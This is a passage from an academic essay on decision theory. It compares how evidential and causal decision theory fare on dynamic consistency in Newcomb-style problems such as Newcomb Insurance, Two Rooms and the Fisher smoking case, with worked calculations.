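Newcomb's Soda also shows why action-determination is not enough for consistency. The payments depend on a random draw and on what the volunteer did. Yudkowsky treats vanilla as the best choice in a decision-determined problem, so he does not count the soda's effect on her tastes as a further fact about her that helps determine the payments. Yet her choice is evidence about the draw, because the draw influenced it.

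We can rebuild Newcomb Insurance without a predictor. Suppose the researchers pay $100 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda and nothing for eating vanilla. After picking an ice cream, the volunteer must bet on whether it matches her soda. A bet on "match" wins $25 if it is right and loses $75 if it is wrong, and a bet on "mismatch" wins $75 if it is right and loses $25 if it is wrong.

A causalist who gives each soda a probability of 0.5 values both plans with a bet on "mismatch" at $75 and both plans with a bet on "match" at $25, so she plans to bet on "mismatch". But after picking an ice cream, she is 90% confident that it matches. Betting on "match" is then worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15 and betting on "mismatch" is worth −$15, so she reverses her plan. If she foresaw this, she would pay up to $50 to bind herself to her original plan beforehand.

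This is a counterexample to the claims that causalists are always consistent in action-determined problems and that they never pay for commitment in them. To repair both claims, we have to assume that the agent's choices are no evidence about the random draws and outside facts in the mechanism. The consistency theorem relies on this assumption, which is called act–state independence. The absence of predictors matters only because predictors are a common reason why independence fails.

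### Are problems with predictors fair?

Causalists have long complained that Newcomb's problem is rigged against them. Gibbard and Harper said that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". James Joyce made the point with two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and gets rich. Rachel admits she would like to be the sort of person who refuses, but says that in this she is wishing for Irene's options. The predictor knew Rachel's type, she says, so $1,000 was the most she could get.

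Yudkowsky agrees that some problems are unfair in this way. In one of his examples, a box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor believes that the agent will choose by alphabetical order. People who maximise expected utility do badly, but this is no criticism of them, because the predictor favours one particular way of thinking. In Newcomb's problem, on the other hand, the predictor cares only about which boxes people take. Anyone who takes one box will probably get the million, whether she is an evidentialist, superstitious or following the alphabet. (Nozick's original predictor was less impartial and left the box empty for people he expected to toss a coin.)

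Yudkowsky therefore treats decision-determined problems as fair, whereas a causalist who makes this complaint accepts only action-determined ones. Yudkowsky grants that holding people responsible only for what they have done sounds just. A causalist can also say that the purpose of deciding is to bring about good consequences through one's acts, so paying people for the decisions they are going to make is as irrelevant to rationality as paying them to believe that the sky is green.

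His best answer to this is a case from Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver stops. The stranded man has no money with him, but he promises a reward when they reach his home. He is a poor liar, and he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert.

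In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol and the reward is $100, so a selfish driver will help if he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. To make a profit, he has to predict whether the passenger will pay, but he has no grudge against rational people and no interest in how the passenger thinks. Evidentialists do no better than causalists, because a passenger who is already home knows he was rescued and learns nothing more about it from paying.

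A causalist has a reason to pay if drivers rely on reputation, because paying now can cause somebody to trust her later. The same is true in a series of Newcomb problems if the predictor relies on past choices. Giving up $1,000 in one round is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting $1 million in the next by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But this reason can disappear if everyone knows how many rounds there will be. If there are five, the causalist will take both boxes in the fifth, and the predictor will expect this whatever she did earlier. She then has nothing to gain by taking one box in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

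Reputation does not help either if the driver judges by the passenger's face. Yudkowsky argues that the problem is no longer action-determined if the passenger blushes even slightly, and that real people are never perfectly opaque. He admits that the real-life case is not strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe that they are trustworthy.

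Parfit's case refutes the objection that problems with predictors are artificial, but it is weaker evidence about dynamic consistency. Even a faint blush makes independence false, but evidence that weak need not lead a causalist to reverse her plan. In Newcomb Insurance, she is sure to reverse it when the predictor is more than 75% accurate, and human judges of character will often be less accurate than that.

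The complaint about fairness also helps causalists less here than in the argument about wealth. There, it explains why Rachel is poorer than Irene without supposing that Rachel made a mistake. In Newcomb Insurance, however, the causalist's own ranking of two bets changes after she does something she planned to do, and a predictor's favouritism towards other people would not explain that change.

### Are deliberate acts evidence about the past?

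If a deliberating agent should treat her acts as evidentially independent of the past, the restriction to independent problems excludes no problems that matter. This view is appealing because it seems odd for an agent to consult statistics about what people like her tend to do while she is making up her mind.

Ahmed and Schwarz both reject this requirement, along with the argument that equates "what will I do?" with "what should I do?". Schwarz reports that Ahmed distinguishes two uses of "I will gamble". It can express a prediction, to which a gambler's past relapses are relevant, or an intention, to which they are not. So his record can be evidence about what he will do even though it gives him no reason to gamble.

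Schwarz is unsure about the two readings, but he thinks the argument fails anyway. Even at the end of deliberation, an agent who doubts her own rationality may expect to do one thing while believing she should do another. He also considers the gambler's record irrelevant, since what matters in decision theory is how mere hypotheses about the past bear on the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor forecast one-boxing, the agent will probably take one box. That hypothesis gives her no reason to do so, and because it is only a hypothesis, it need not influence her deliberation.

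Others have tried to show that the evidence disappears when an agent knows her own mind well enough, an argument known as the tickle defence. In Newcomb's problem, she may already feel inclined towards one box. If the predictor based the forecast on this inclination, then once she has noticed it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence can work given an adequate account of rational deliberation, although he describes his proposal as modest. The defence fails if the predictor also foresaw whether the agent would follow her inclination, because her choice then remains evidence even after she has taken the inclination into account.

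A further difficulty arises if the agent treats her acts as independent of the past only while she is deliberating about them. Once she has taken her boxes in Newcomb Insurance, she is no longer deliberating about that choice. She can then see as well as any observer that the predictor probably foresaw it, and she reverses her plan about the bet. Ahmed says in *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective* that distinguishing the agent's perspective from the observer's in this way implies dynamic inconsistency.

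### Options as interventions

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) examines a more precise way to justify independence, which is Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's 1994 proposal to treat an agent's options as interventions. An intervention on a variable is a cause from outside the system that sets the variable's value. Suppose health-conscious people tend to take a certain drug. As Schwarz explains, if researchers pay people in an experiment to take the drug, taking it no longer depends on concern for one's health, and the two are no longer correlated.

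The proposal relies on the Causal Markov Condition, a principle about causal graphs. Roughly, two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have conditioned on something they both affect. An intervention has no causes within the graph, so it should be independent of everything it does not affect, including a forecast already made. If an evidentialist conditions on "I intervene to take both boxes", she gets the causalist's answer. On this view, the two sides in Newcomb's problem agree that we should maximise conditional expected utility but disagree about what a choice is.

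One objection is that somebody who faces a reliable predictor has no reason to believe that she is intervening. The interventionist can accept this. In Stern's version of the reply, the agent should then be confident that she is not making a genuine choice. But the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so she should ignore the possibility that she isn't making one and choose as if she were.

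Stern finds two gaps in Meek and Glymour's argument. One is that the Causal Markov Condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent acts on her own degrees of confidence, and events can be correlated under these even when they are independent under the chances. He imagines two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, the optimist gives them 0.4 each, and both treat the events as independent. If I think each forecaster is equally likely to be right, my probability for bad air is 0.6. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes me two-thirds confident in the pessimist, which raises my probability for bad air to about 0.67.

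A choice can also be evidence even when it is treated as an intervention. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to be one of two types of person. For one type, the chance of taking one box and the chance of a one-boxing forecast are both 0.9. For the other, both are 0.1. Choice and forecast are independent within each type. But if she takes one box, she becomes 90% confident that she is the first type, and her probability for a one-boxing forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

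To close this gap, Stern suggests that a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that she will take each option. He calls this Chance Transparency. Let P₁, …, P_n be the chance distributions she considers possible, with weights α₁, …, α_n. If they all give option A the same chance c and all treat A as independent of a state K, then her own probabilities do so too:

P(A | K) = Σ αᵢ c Pᵢ(K) / Σ αᵢ Pᵢ(K) = c = P(A)

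In the example with two types, the agent would have to know her type, and she would then learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice.

The other gap appears when the agent has information about the effects of her choice. Stern describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition. She finds smoking slightly unpleasant, and it can't change the baby's genes. But given what the oracle has told her, deciding to smoke would be evidence against the genetic condition, because it would supply another explanation for the low weight. This is true even if her decision is an intervention.

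For such cases, Stern considers a stronger condition, Chance Indifference, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. The oracle's news would raise the chance of smoking above one half, so the woman would no longer have a genuine choice. Stern uses this to support a different way of updating, in which she should suppose that some outside cause will make the baby underweight. This leaves her choice as open as before.

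These are strict conditions for calling a decision a choice. Upbringing, genes and personality incline people towards some options, and few of us know by how much. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern accepts that the conditions may be too demanding, and says that rejecting them could begin a new argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach.

Even if we accept the conditions, the consistency theorem does not apply to Newcomb Insurance. An agent who has taken both boxes no longer has to decide how many to take, so she has no reason to ignore the likelihood that she was not intervening. She should expect the predictor to have been right, so a bet on "accurate" will look better to her than the bet she planned. The interventionist could answer that the agent never made a genuine choice and so never had the kind of plan that rational agents must keep.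 But she still has to place a bet, and CDT ranks the two bets differently before and after she takes the boxes.

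## Why restricted problems cannot tell the theories apart

If an evidentialist treats her options as interventions, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causalist does. Any other defence of act–state independence leads her to the same choice. CDT is dynamically consistent when acts and states are independent, but EDT and CDT then recommend the same options, so a proof that CDT is consistent in these problems also proves that EDT is.

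### The equivalence

Suppose that P(K | A) = P(K) for every available act A and every state K. Then:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K) = Σ P(K) u(A, K) = U(A)

The middle step replaces each conditional probability with the equal unconditional probability. The resulting sum is also ordinary expected utility. By definition, a conservative theory agrees with ordinary expected utility under independence, so every conservative theory ranks the acts in this order.

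The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference between the theories to the states in a decision table. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires states that are causally independent of them. If the same states meet both requirements, evidentialists and causalists can use the same table.

The result extends to sequences of choices. Dynamic consistency depends only on which plans are acceptable at each node, so if the same plans are acceptable under two theories at every node, either both theories are dynamically consistent or neither is.

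Independence also has to last as the agent moves through the tree. Suppose that each state settles what she would observe after any series of acts. Let S_n be the set of states in which the acts leading towards node n would take her there. For any plan p that includes those acts, and any state K in S_n:

P(K | p and n) = P(K | p) / P(S_n | p) = P(K) / P(S_n)

Since p does not appear on the right-hand side, her remaining choices at n are still no evidence about the state. V and U therefore agree at every node she could reach. This argument treats a plan as the proposition that she has a certain strategy. On the material reading, the fruit grower's plan to leave her fruit was evidence about the forecast even though her strategy was not, so EDT and CDT could still rank her plans differently.

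A theory could maximise expected utility if independence holds and otherwise pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This theory is conservative, so the consistency theorem for CDT also covers it. The theorem is clearly not evidence for choosing alphabetically, and it is no better as evidence for CDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem.

Problems in this class can still test how a theory scores gambles. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an online essay, separates that question from the question of what to suppose when considering an act. Under independence, EDT and CDT no longer differ over what to suppose, but people can still disagree about scoring. The agent with the Allais preferences, who paid one penny to move a switch and another to move it back, reversed her plan although her acts were no evidence about the dice. Someone who values dynamic consistency can therefore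 use this class to argue for expected utility against theories that permit those preferences, but the argument supports EDT and CDT equally.

### A causal theory that turned out to be evidential

Ordinary problems may not even reveal which theory somebody holds. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, examines a proposal by Dorothy Edgington. She weights each consequence C of an act A by the probability, on the assumption that one does A, that A will bring C about. Mohajeri writes the value of an act as:

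Σ P(A causally influences C | A) v(C)

Suppose a long life is worth 10, a short life 0 and the pleasure of smoking 1. Smokers have a 60% chance of cancer and people who quit have a 20% chance. If smoking causes the extra cancers, Edgington's theory, EDT and CDT all assign smoking a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting a value of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.

In the Fisher case, the percentages are the same, but a gene causes both the cancers and the tendency to smoke. CDT now recommends smoking, because smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility whether or not the agent has the gene. Edgington wanted her theory to recommend smoking too, but Mohajeri calculates that it gives the same values as before, 5 and 8. The consequence "short life with the pleasure of smoking" counts as an effect of smoking because smoking causes the pleasure, so its weight is the probability of a short life given that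 one smokes, which is the weight EDT uses.

Edgington valued smoking at 11 and quitting at 0 by asking only whether the act influences how long one lives. Mohajeri objects that her general formula applies to whole consequences, and that the answer would change if she picked a different component of the consequence. He argues that her theory gives EDT's verdict in every decision problem. If he is right, a consistency theorem for this "causal" theory would be a theorem about EDT. The ordinary smoking case could not have shown this, because all three theories agree there.

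### How far apart the theories can be

Without exact independence, the difference between an act's desirability and its causal expected utility is:

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] u(A, K)

This difference has a simple limit. Let δ be the total variation distance between P(K | A) and P(K), which is the most that supposing A can change the probability of any set of states. Let R be the gap between the best and worst results that A could have. Then:

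|V(A) − U(A)| ≤ δR

The changes in probability must add up to zero, so supposing A shifts a total probability of δ from some states to others. Each unit shifted can change the expected value by at most R.

In the Fisher case, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to smoke or quit has a 40% chance of cancer. The causal expected utility of smoking is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7, while its desirability is 5. Since δ is 0.2 and R is 10, the gap of 2 equals the limit. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who is equally likely to take one box or both initially assigns the million a probability of 0.5. Conditioning on either act changes this probability by 0.49, so V and U differ by $490,000 for each act.

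The theories can still recommend the same act when V and U differ. EDT must prefer A to B if A's causal advantage over B exceeds the sum of δR for the two acts. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has a causal advantage of $1,000, and R is $1,000,000 for each act. The theories therefore agree if the two values of δ add up to less than 0.001.

For a predictor with the same accuracy p about both choices, they add up to 2p − 1, which gives a threshold of 50.05%. A direct calculation confirms it. An evidentialist takes one box if:

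p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem exactly when the predictor's accuracy, p, exceeds 0.5005. If the transparent box contained $100,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be 0.55. If the predictor is better at foreseeing one choice than the other, the recommendation depends on how much more likely the million is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. With the standard prizes, the difference has to exceed 0.1 percentage points.

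Evidentialists and causalists can make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but plan differently for a later bet. Suppose the predictor is 50.04% accurate, so that both take both boxes. Afterwards, the agent can pay $500.20 for a bet that returns $1,000 if the opaque box is empty. A causalist who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the box is empty expects the bet to lose 20 cents, so she plans to decline it. After she takes both boxes, that probability rises to 0.5004, so she expects to gain 20 cents and accepts. An evidentialist plans from the start to accept.

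The same limit applies to these reversals, so weaker evidence makes them smaller, just as it makes disagreements with EDT smaller. After an act A, the causal advantage of one continuation over another can change by at most δ times the range of the difference between their payoffs. In Newcomb Insurance, this range is $200 for an agent who has taken both boxes. When her probability for a one-boxing forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.01, the advantage of betting "inaccurate" therefore falls by 0.59 × $200 = $118.

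### Making independence a requirement of rationality

A causalist could answer, as Rothfus does in his dissertation, that independence is no restriction because rational agents always satisfy it. He thinks CDT is right about single Newcomb problems and wants to explain how a correct theory of single choices could lead to the inconsistencies Ahmed describes. His answer is Autonomy, the requirement that evidential and causal import coincide. He proves that Autonomy is sufficient for a causalist to be dynamically consistent.

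Building on Ahmed's work, he also gives a recipe for turning a causalist's violations of Autonomy into dynamic inconsistencies. The $500.20 bet suggests a simple one. Suppose an act A raises the agent's probability for a state K that she cannot influence. After A, offer her a bet on K at a price between its old and new expected values. If A is not already part of her best plan, add a bonus for doing A large enough to make it so. An orthodox causalist will plan to do A and decline the bet, but will accept it after doing A. If A lowers the probability of K, a bet against K has the same effect.

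This gives a partial converse to the consistency theorem. Suppose that adding such bets and bonuses to any problem in a class always gives another problem in the class, and that these additions do not change the agent's probabilities. Then orthodox CDT is consistent in every problem in the class only if independence holds in all of them, in which case EDT and CDT never disagree in that class. A causalist who wants a class where her theory is always consistent but sometimes disagrees with EDT has to exclude some of these bets.

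Rothfus accepts the consequence for Autonomy. He holds that, for fully rational agents, causalist behaviour is the same as maximising desirability, and he considers this perhaps the most surprising result of his approach.

Ellery Eells reached a similar position from the evidentialist side with his version of the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out his derivation. Let C be a common cause of the agent's act A and a state S, such as the gene in the Fisher case. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that C can influence her act only through those beliefs and desires, so:

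P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

If she is certain of T, then C is no evidence about A. Evidential relevance is symmetric, so A is no evidence about C, and therefore none about S either:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

An evidentialist who knows her own mind this well smokes in the Fisher case and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Khan tests a later version by Huttegger, in which the agent learns her own beliefs and desires by deliberating. Khan finds that it leads evidentialists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, however the deliberation proceeds, but that reconciling the theories in Death in Damascus requires more questionable assumptions. In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, survival adds 10 to the agent's utility and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1.

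The difference comes partly from the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, once the million is equally likely given either act, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the million is. In Death in Damascus, suppose the probability that Death is in Damascus no longer depends on the act, and call it d. Staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 9d − (1 − d) = 10d − 1, so the agent should flee if d is above 0.55 and stay if it is below. EDT and CDT agree at every value of d, but which act they recommend depends on the value at which deliberation happened to end.

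If Autonomy is correct, everyone should take both boxes, as causalists claim. But the support for that answer then comes from whatever justifies Autonomy, not from the consistency theorem. An evidentialist who accepts Autonomy can cite the same theorem in support of EDT.

### Other conditions under which the theories agree

Yudkowsky claims that rivals can at best match CDT in action-determined problems. But evidentialists and causalists pick different ice creams in Newcomb's Soda, so matching CDT's advice also requires independence.

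One of his medical examples shows how information can restore agreement between the two theories. Among people with a certain gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, but people with the gene tend to chew. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. The chance of dying is then about 81% given chewing and 20% given not chewing, so an evidentialist who knows nothing else about herself refuses the gum. Once she has the result of a genetic test, chewing is no longer evidence about the gene, and she should chew according to both theories, whatever the result.

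Another condition concerns complete histories, which record everything the agent observes and does. Let P_s(h) be the probability of history h given that she has strategy s. A problem is formally causal if P_s(h) = P_s′(h) whenever s and s′ both prescribe all the acts in h. The probability of a history may then depend on what she does in it, but not on what she would have done in situations that don't arise in it.

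Newcomb's problem and Newcomb Insurance are formally causal because taking one box and taking both never produce the same history. The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is not formally causal, because two strategies can produce the same history with different probabilities. One strategy is to always take one box. The other is to take both boxes on seeing the million and one on seeing an empty box. Under either strategy, the agent may see an empty box and take it alone. With a 99% accurate predictor, this history has a probability of 0.01 under the first strategy and 0.99 under the second.

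An evidentialist who ranks strategies is dynamically consistent in every formally causal problem. Let s be a best strategy, and let s′ differ from it only from node n onwards. The two strategies give the same probability to every history that avoids n, so they also give the same probability to reaching n. Call it P(n). Then:

V(s′) − V(s) = P(n) [V_n(s′) − V_n(s)]

Here V_n is the expected value at n of continuing with the strategy. These values do not depend on what she would have done elsewhere, because the problem is formally causal. If s′ had a better continuation at n than s, it would also have been better at the start, so s would not have been a best strategy.

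CDT agrees with EDT in these problems if the probabilities of what would happen under a strategy also do not depend on which strategy the agent actually has. A causalist then uses the probabilities P_s(h) to evaluate s whatever she expects to do, so U(s) = V(s). Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition. If the agent is going to take both boxes, taking only one would probably get her nothing, whereas people who do take one box usually get the million.

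### Restrictions that leave Newcomb's problem in

Some consistency results for EDT and CDT therefore cover problems in which the theories disagree. The table compares them for an evidentialist who ranks strategies and a causalist who ranks plans by her current probabilities.

| Class of problems | EDT | Orthodox CDT | Includes Newcomb's problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act–state independence holds throughout | consistent | consistent | no |
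| No choice comes after news | consistent | can reverse plans | yes |
| No choice comes after another choice | can reverse plans | consistent | yes |
| Formally causal | consistent | can reverse plans | yes |

Among problems in which the agent makes no choice after learning something new, consistency favours EDT, because the causalist abandons her plan in Newcomb Insurance. Among problems in which no choice follows another, it favours CDT, because the evidentialist with transparent boxes plans to leave the $1,000 behind and then takes it. Each class excludes the cases in which one of the theories is inconsistent. Using either result to argue for a theory therefore requires a separate reason to care more about that class. There is no obvious one in ordinary life, where people constantly act, learn something and act again.

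Brian Weatherson argues that his Single Choice Principle, with further assumptions, leads to a form of CDT that allows only ratifiable options. According to *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, the principle requires planning and acting to agree when the agent faces only one real choice, so if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, it must be rational to do X there.

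The essay replies that someone who decides in advance evaluates a whole gamble, including branches she may never reach, while someone already at the decision point evaluates only what remains. It adds that violating the principle does not expose an agent to a sure loss, as Weatherson himself notes. Whether or not that reply succeeds, Weatherson's argument avoids the equivalence proof only because the principle covers problems where acts are evidence.

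Newcomb's problem belongs to both classes. The agent makes one choice and then opens the box, so she has no chance to abandon a plan. An evidentialist takes one box, a causalist takes both, and each is dynamically consistent.

Schwarz's result for permissive CDT, which allows any ratifiable plan, applies to simple sequences in which no relevant news arrives between choices. EDT is also consistent in such sequences when no news comes before the first choice, so both theories pass the test here, even though they differ on how many boxes to take. They pass it in different ways. An evidentialist with finitely many plans always has an acceptable one, because at least one plan has the highest desirability. In Newcomb Insurance, permissive CDT allows no plan, so an agent who follows it has none to abandon.

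These results still help defend each theory. The result for EDT refutes the idea that an agent must reverse her plans if she treats her acts as evidence about things she can't influence. Schwarz's result refutes the idea that a causalist who believes in a reliable predictor must be inconsistent. Neither result shows that the other theory is wrong about Newcomb's problem.

### Consistency without restrictions

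In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, Rothfus extends the difficulty to every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates, then surveys the possible lessons. The logical options are to give up one of the postulates, to reject the epistemic assumptions behind the charges of inconsistency, as Autonomy does, or to stop requiring dynamic consistency.

In Newcomb Insurance, a conservative theory is dynamically inconsistent if it always approves at least one plan and never approves a plan when another would pay more whatever the forecast was. After the agent has taken one box or both, only the bet remains, and the bet is no further evidence about the forecast. Independence now holds, so with a 99% accurate predictor any conservative theory approves only betting "accurate". To be consistent, the theory can approve only plans that end with this bet. But each of those plans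 pays $50 less than some other plan, whatever the forecast was, so the theory can approve none of them.

The theories handle this conflict differently. EDT approves the plan to take one box and bet "accurate", although taking both and betting "inaccurate" would pay $50 more whatever the forecast. Permissive CDT approves no plan. Orthodox CDT approves a plan that ends with betting "inaccurate" but later rejects it.

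When the boxes are transparent, a conservative theory recommends taking both once the agent has looked, so to be consistent it must permit only the plan to take both whatever she sees. EDT meets this condition if the agent reads her plans as Bradley indicatives, and it is then both conservative and consistent in the two problems.

*Deference and Decision* (forthcoming, listed on PhilPeople) establishes another conflict for theories that agree with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree. Such a theory cannot always both ignore the value of events that the agent's evidence rules out and choose what a better-informed version of her would choose.

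Such a conflict can arise without a predictor, as when a student decides whether to study. Passing adds 10 to his utility and studying subtracts 2. If his choice gives him no evidence about how the result depends on it, EDT and CDT both value studying at 6 and not studying at 3.

Suppose a better-informed student knows that he will pass but has not yet decided whether to study. If he may not use the value of failing, his choice must stay the same when we change that value. If we made failing as good as passing, EDT and CDT would both imply that he should save himself the effort, so he should not study in the original case either. The same reasoning applies to a student who knows that he will fail. The uninformed student knows that he would not study whichever result he learned, so by the principle about better-informed selves he should not study now. But EDT and CDT both imply that he should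 study.

This kind of news also falls outside the equivalence proof, which assumed that what the agent observes depends only on the state and on what she has already done. News of the exam result depends on an act the student has not yet performed. Stern calls information about the effects of one's choice "exotic evidence". Once the student knows that he will pass, not studying would be evidence that he would have passed whether or not he studied, so independence no longer holds.

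EDT now recommends not studying, which gives him 10 instead of 8. CDT still recommends studying. If he initially thought he was equally likely to study or not, the news raises his probability that he would pass either way from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.55, or about 0.55. The causal expected utility of not studying is therefore about 5.5, compared with 8 for studying. This calculation includes the risk of a failure that he knows will not happen. An evidentialist ignores that risk, but before hearing the news he has to reject the advice he would give himself after hearing it.

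## Changing the decision theory instead of restricting the problems

EDT and CDT specify what an agent should suppose when she considers an option. Neither theory alone specifies whether her options are single acts or whole plans, or how much weight she should give an earlier plan once she is partway through it. Decision theorists who dislike the reversals in problems with predictors can therefore revise their assumptions about options or earlier plans instead of excluding those problems.

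### Two Rooms and the Guaranteed Principle

The buyer in Adversarial Offer pays $0.20 to avoid a purchase that he knows he will find attractive. He does this because causalists predict their later acts as an observer would but ignore what their present acts indicate about the past. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* uses a similar case to show that CDT conflicts with a principle about which decisions a rational agent would rather face.

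In Spencer's terms, a decision guarantees $40 if the agent knows that some particular option would pay $40, and it forces $40 if she knows that every option would. Under the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Spencer derives this from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. A decision that forces $40 is better than one that forces $35, and adding options to the first can't make it worse for someone who will choose well. The principle doesn't cover people who expect to choose badly, since they may have good reason to avoid temptation.

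The case starts from a single choice called the Frustrater. An envelope contains $40, and two opaque boxes, A and B, contain $100 between them. The agent may take one of the three. A reliable predictor put all $100 in B if he expected her to take A, and in A if he expected her to take B. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever probabilities a causalist gives to these arrangements, the causal expected utilities of A and B add to $100. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, so she never takes the envelope.

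In Two Rooms, she first chooses between Room 1, where she gets $35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. Room 2 offers a guaranteed $40, so she should prefer it. But she knows that she would take a box there and that it would probably be empty. Suppose she thinks it 40% likely that box A holds all $100, 40% likely that box B does and 20% likely that each holds $50. If one box holds all the money, she gives herself a 20% chance of taking it. Entering Room 2 is then worth 0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, so she chooses Room 1.

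### Valuing present and future acts alike

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces this violation to CDT's different treatment of present and future acts, and proposes a version of CDT that values them the same way. In Two Rooms, an agent who does this can evaluate the plan "enter Room 2 and take A" with her present probabilities for what A contains, as she would if she were already in front of the boxes. The plans to take A and to take B are together worth $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. She therefore enters Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires.

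Spencer considers a reconciliation of this kind and rejects it, because he thinks nobody can choose a sequence of acts. On his view, the agent at the door can choose a room but not a box. Researchers in decision-theoretic planning normally assume that an agent can rank plans by their expected values, but the philosopher John Pollock argued that this assumption conflicts with classical decision theory. He concluded that a defender of plans must first show that the classical theory is wrong wherever the two disagree.

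The plan-based causalist satisfies the principle in Two Rooms but ends up poorer. She enters Room 2, takes a box and gets almost nothing if the predictor is nearly infallible, whereas the orthodox causalist leaves with $35. Spencer thinks the orthodox causalist's mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2, and he doesn't blame her for choosing Room 1 given that disposition. Plan-based CDT doesn't change the disposition. The $50 also depends on probabilities that the plan-based causalist would have to give up once she settled on a box. Schwarz raises this difficulty for any view on which one should follow the plan with the highest causal expected utility.

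Rothfus himself shows that valuing present and future acts alike does not always satisfy the Guaranteed Principle. The principle can fail when the first act changes the agent's probabilities. Suppose she can enter Room 1, which pays $35, or Room 2, where she can take either $40 or a sealed box. A 90% accurate predictor put $100 in the box if he expected her to enter Room 2 and left it empty otherwise. She is almost sure she will choose Room 1, so she thinks the box is about 10% likely to be full. If she entered Room 2, that probability would rise to 90% and she would take the box.

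If she values entering Room 2 by the plan she expects to carry out, using her present probabilities, entering is worth about $10. She therefore chooses Room 1, which violates the principle. If she instead values it by her best plan, she enters Room 2 to take the $40 and then changes her mind, as she does in Newcomb Insurance.

Spencer does not regard every such loss as irrational. In a variant that he calls Ahmed's Insurance, the transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected one-boxing and a debt of $50 if he expected two-boxing. The agent then places one of the two bets from Newcomb Insurance. If she starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely, and the predictor is 90% accurate, a causalist values her plans as follows:

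| Plan | Value before she takes any boxes | Value when she bets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | −$25 | $55 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $35 | −$45 |

At first, taking both boxes looks $10 better to her whichever bet she will make later. When she comes to bet, "accurate" looks better whichever boxes she took. She therefore loses $15 for certain, when she could have gained $25 for certain. Spencer compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma and accepts that both choose rationally. Plan-based CDT does not prevent the loss, because the plan that is best at the start ends with a bet she will no longer want to make.

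In Two Rooms, by contrast, a conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences over plans can't explain why she stays out. Suppose she thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $100. Both before and after entering Room 2, she values the plans to take A, B and the envelope at $50, $50 and $40, all more than $35.

Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that causalists can also take the envelope if they are averse to risk. On Buchak's theory, for instance, an agent may value a gamble that pays $100 with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at p² × $100. If she thinks each box is 50% likely to hold all the money, each is worth $25 to her, so she takes the envelope and can safely enter Room 2. But she will prefer a box again once she is more than about 63% confident that it is full. Buchak's theory also permits the Allais preferences, which bring back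 reversals that don't involve predictors. Solomon grants that risk aversion cannot solve all of CDT's problems.

### Two evidential agents and one causal agent

Everitt and colleagues define exactly what an agent evaluates under each of their two sequential versions of EDT and their single version of CDT. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation, and π the policy that the agent will follow afterwards. In the action version of EDT, the value of a is:

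V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The sum is over the possible observations e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from then on. The policy version of EDT replaces P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, a, π), so the agent's future actions also count as evidence about what she will observe next. CDT uses P(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) means setting the action from outside, which provides no evidence about the hidden facts that would normally influence it.

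A second version of CDT would set all future actions as well, but it would assign the same values, because later actions cannot influence an earlier observation and setting them provides no evidence about it.

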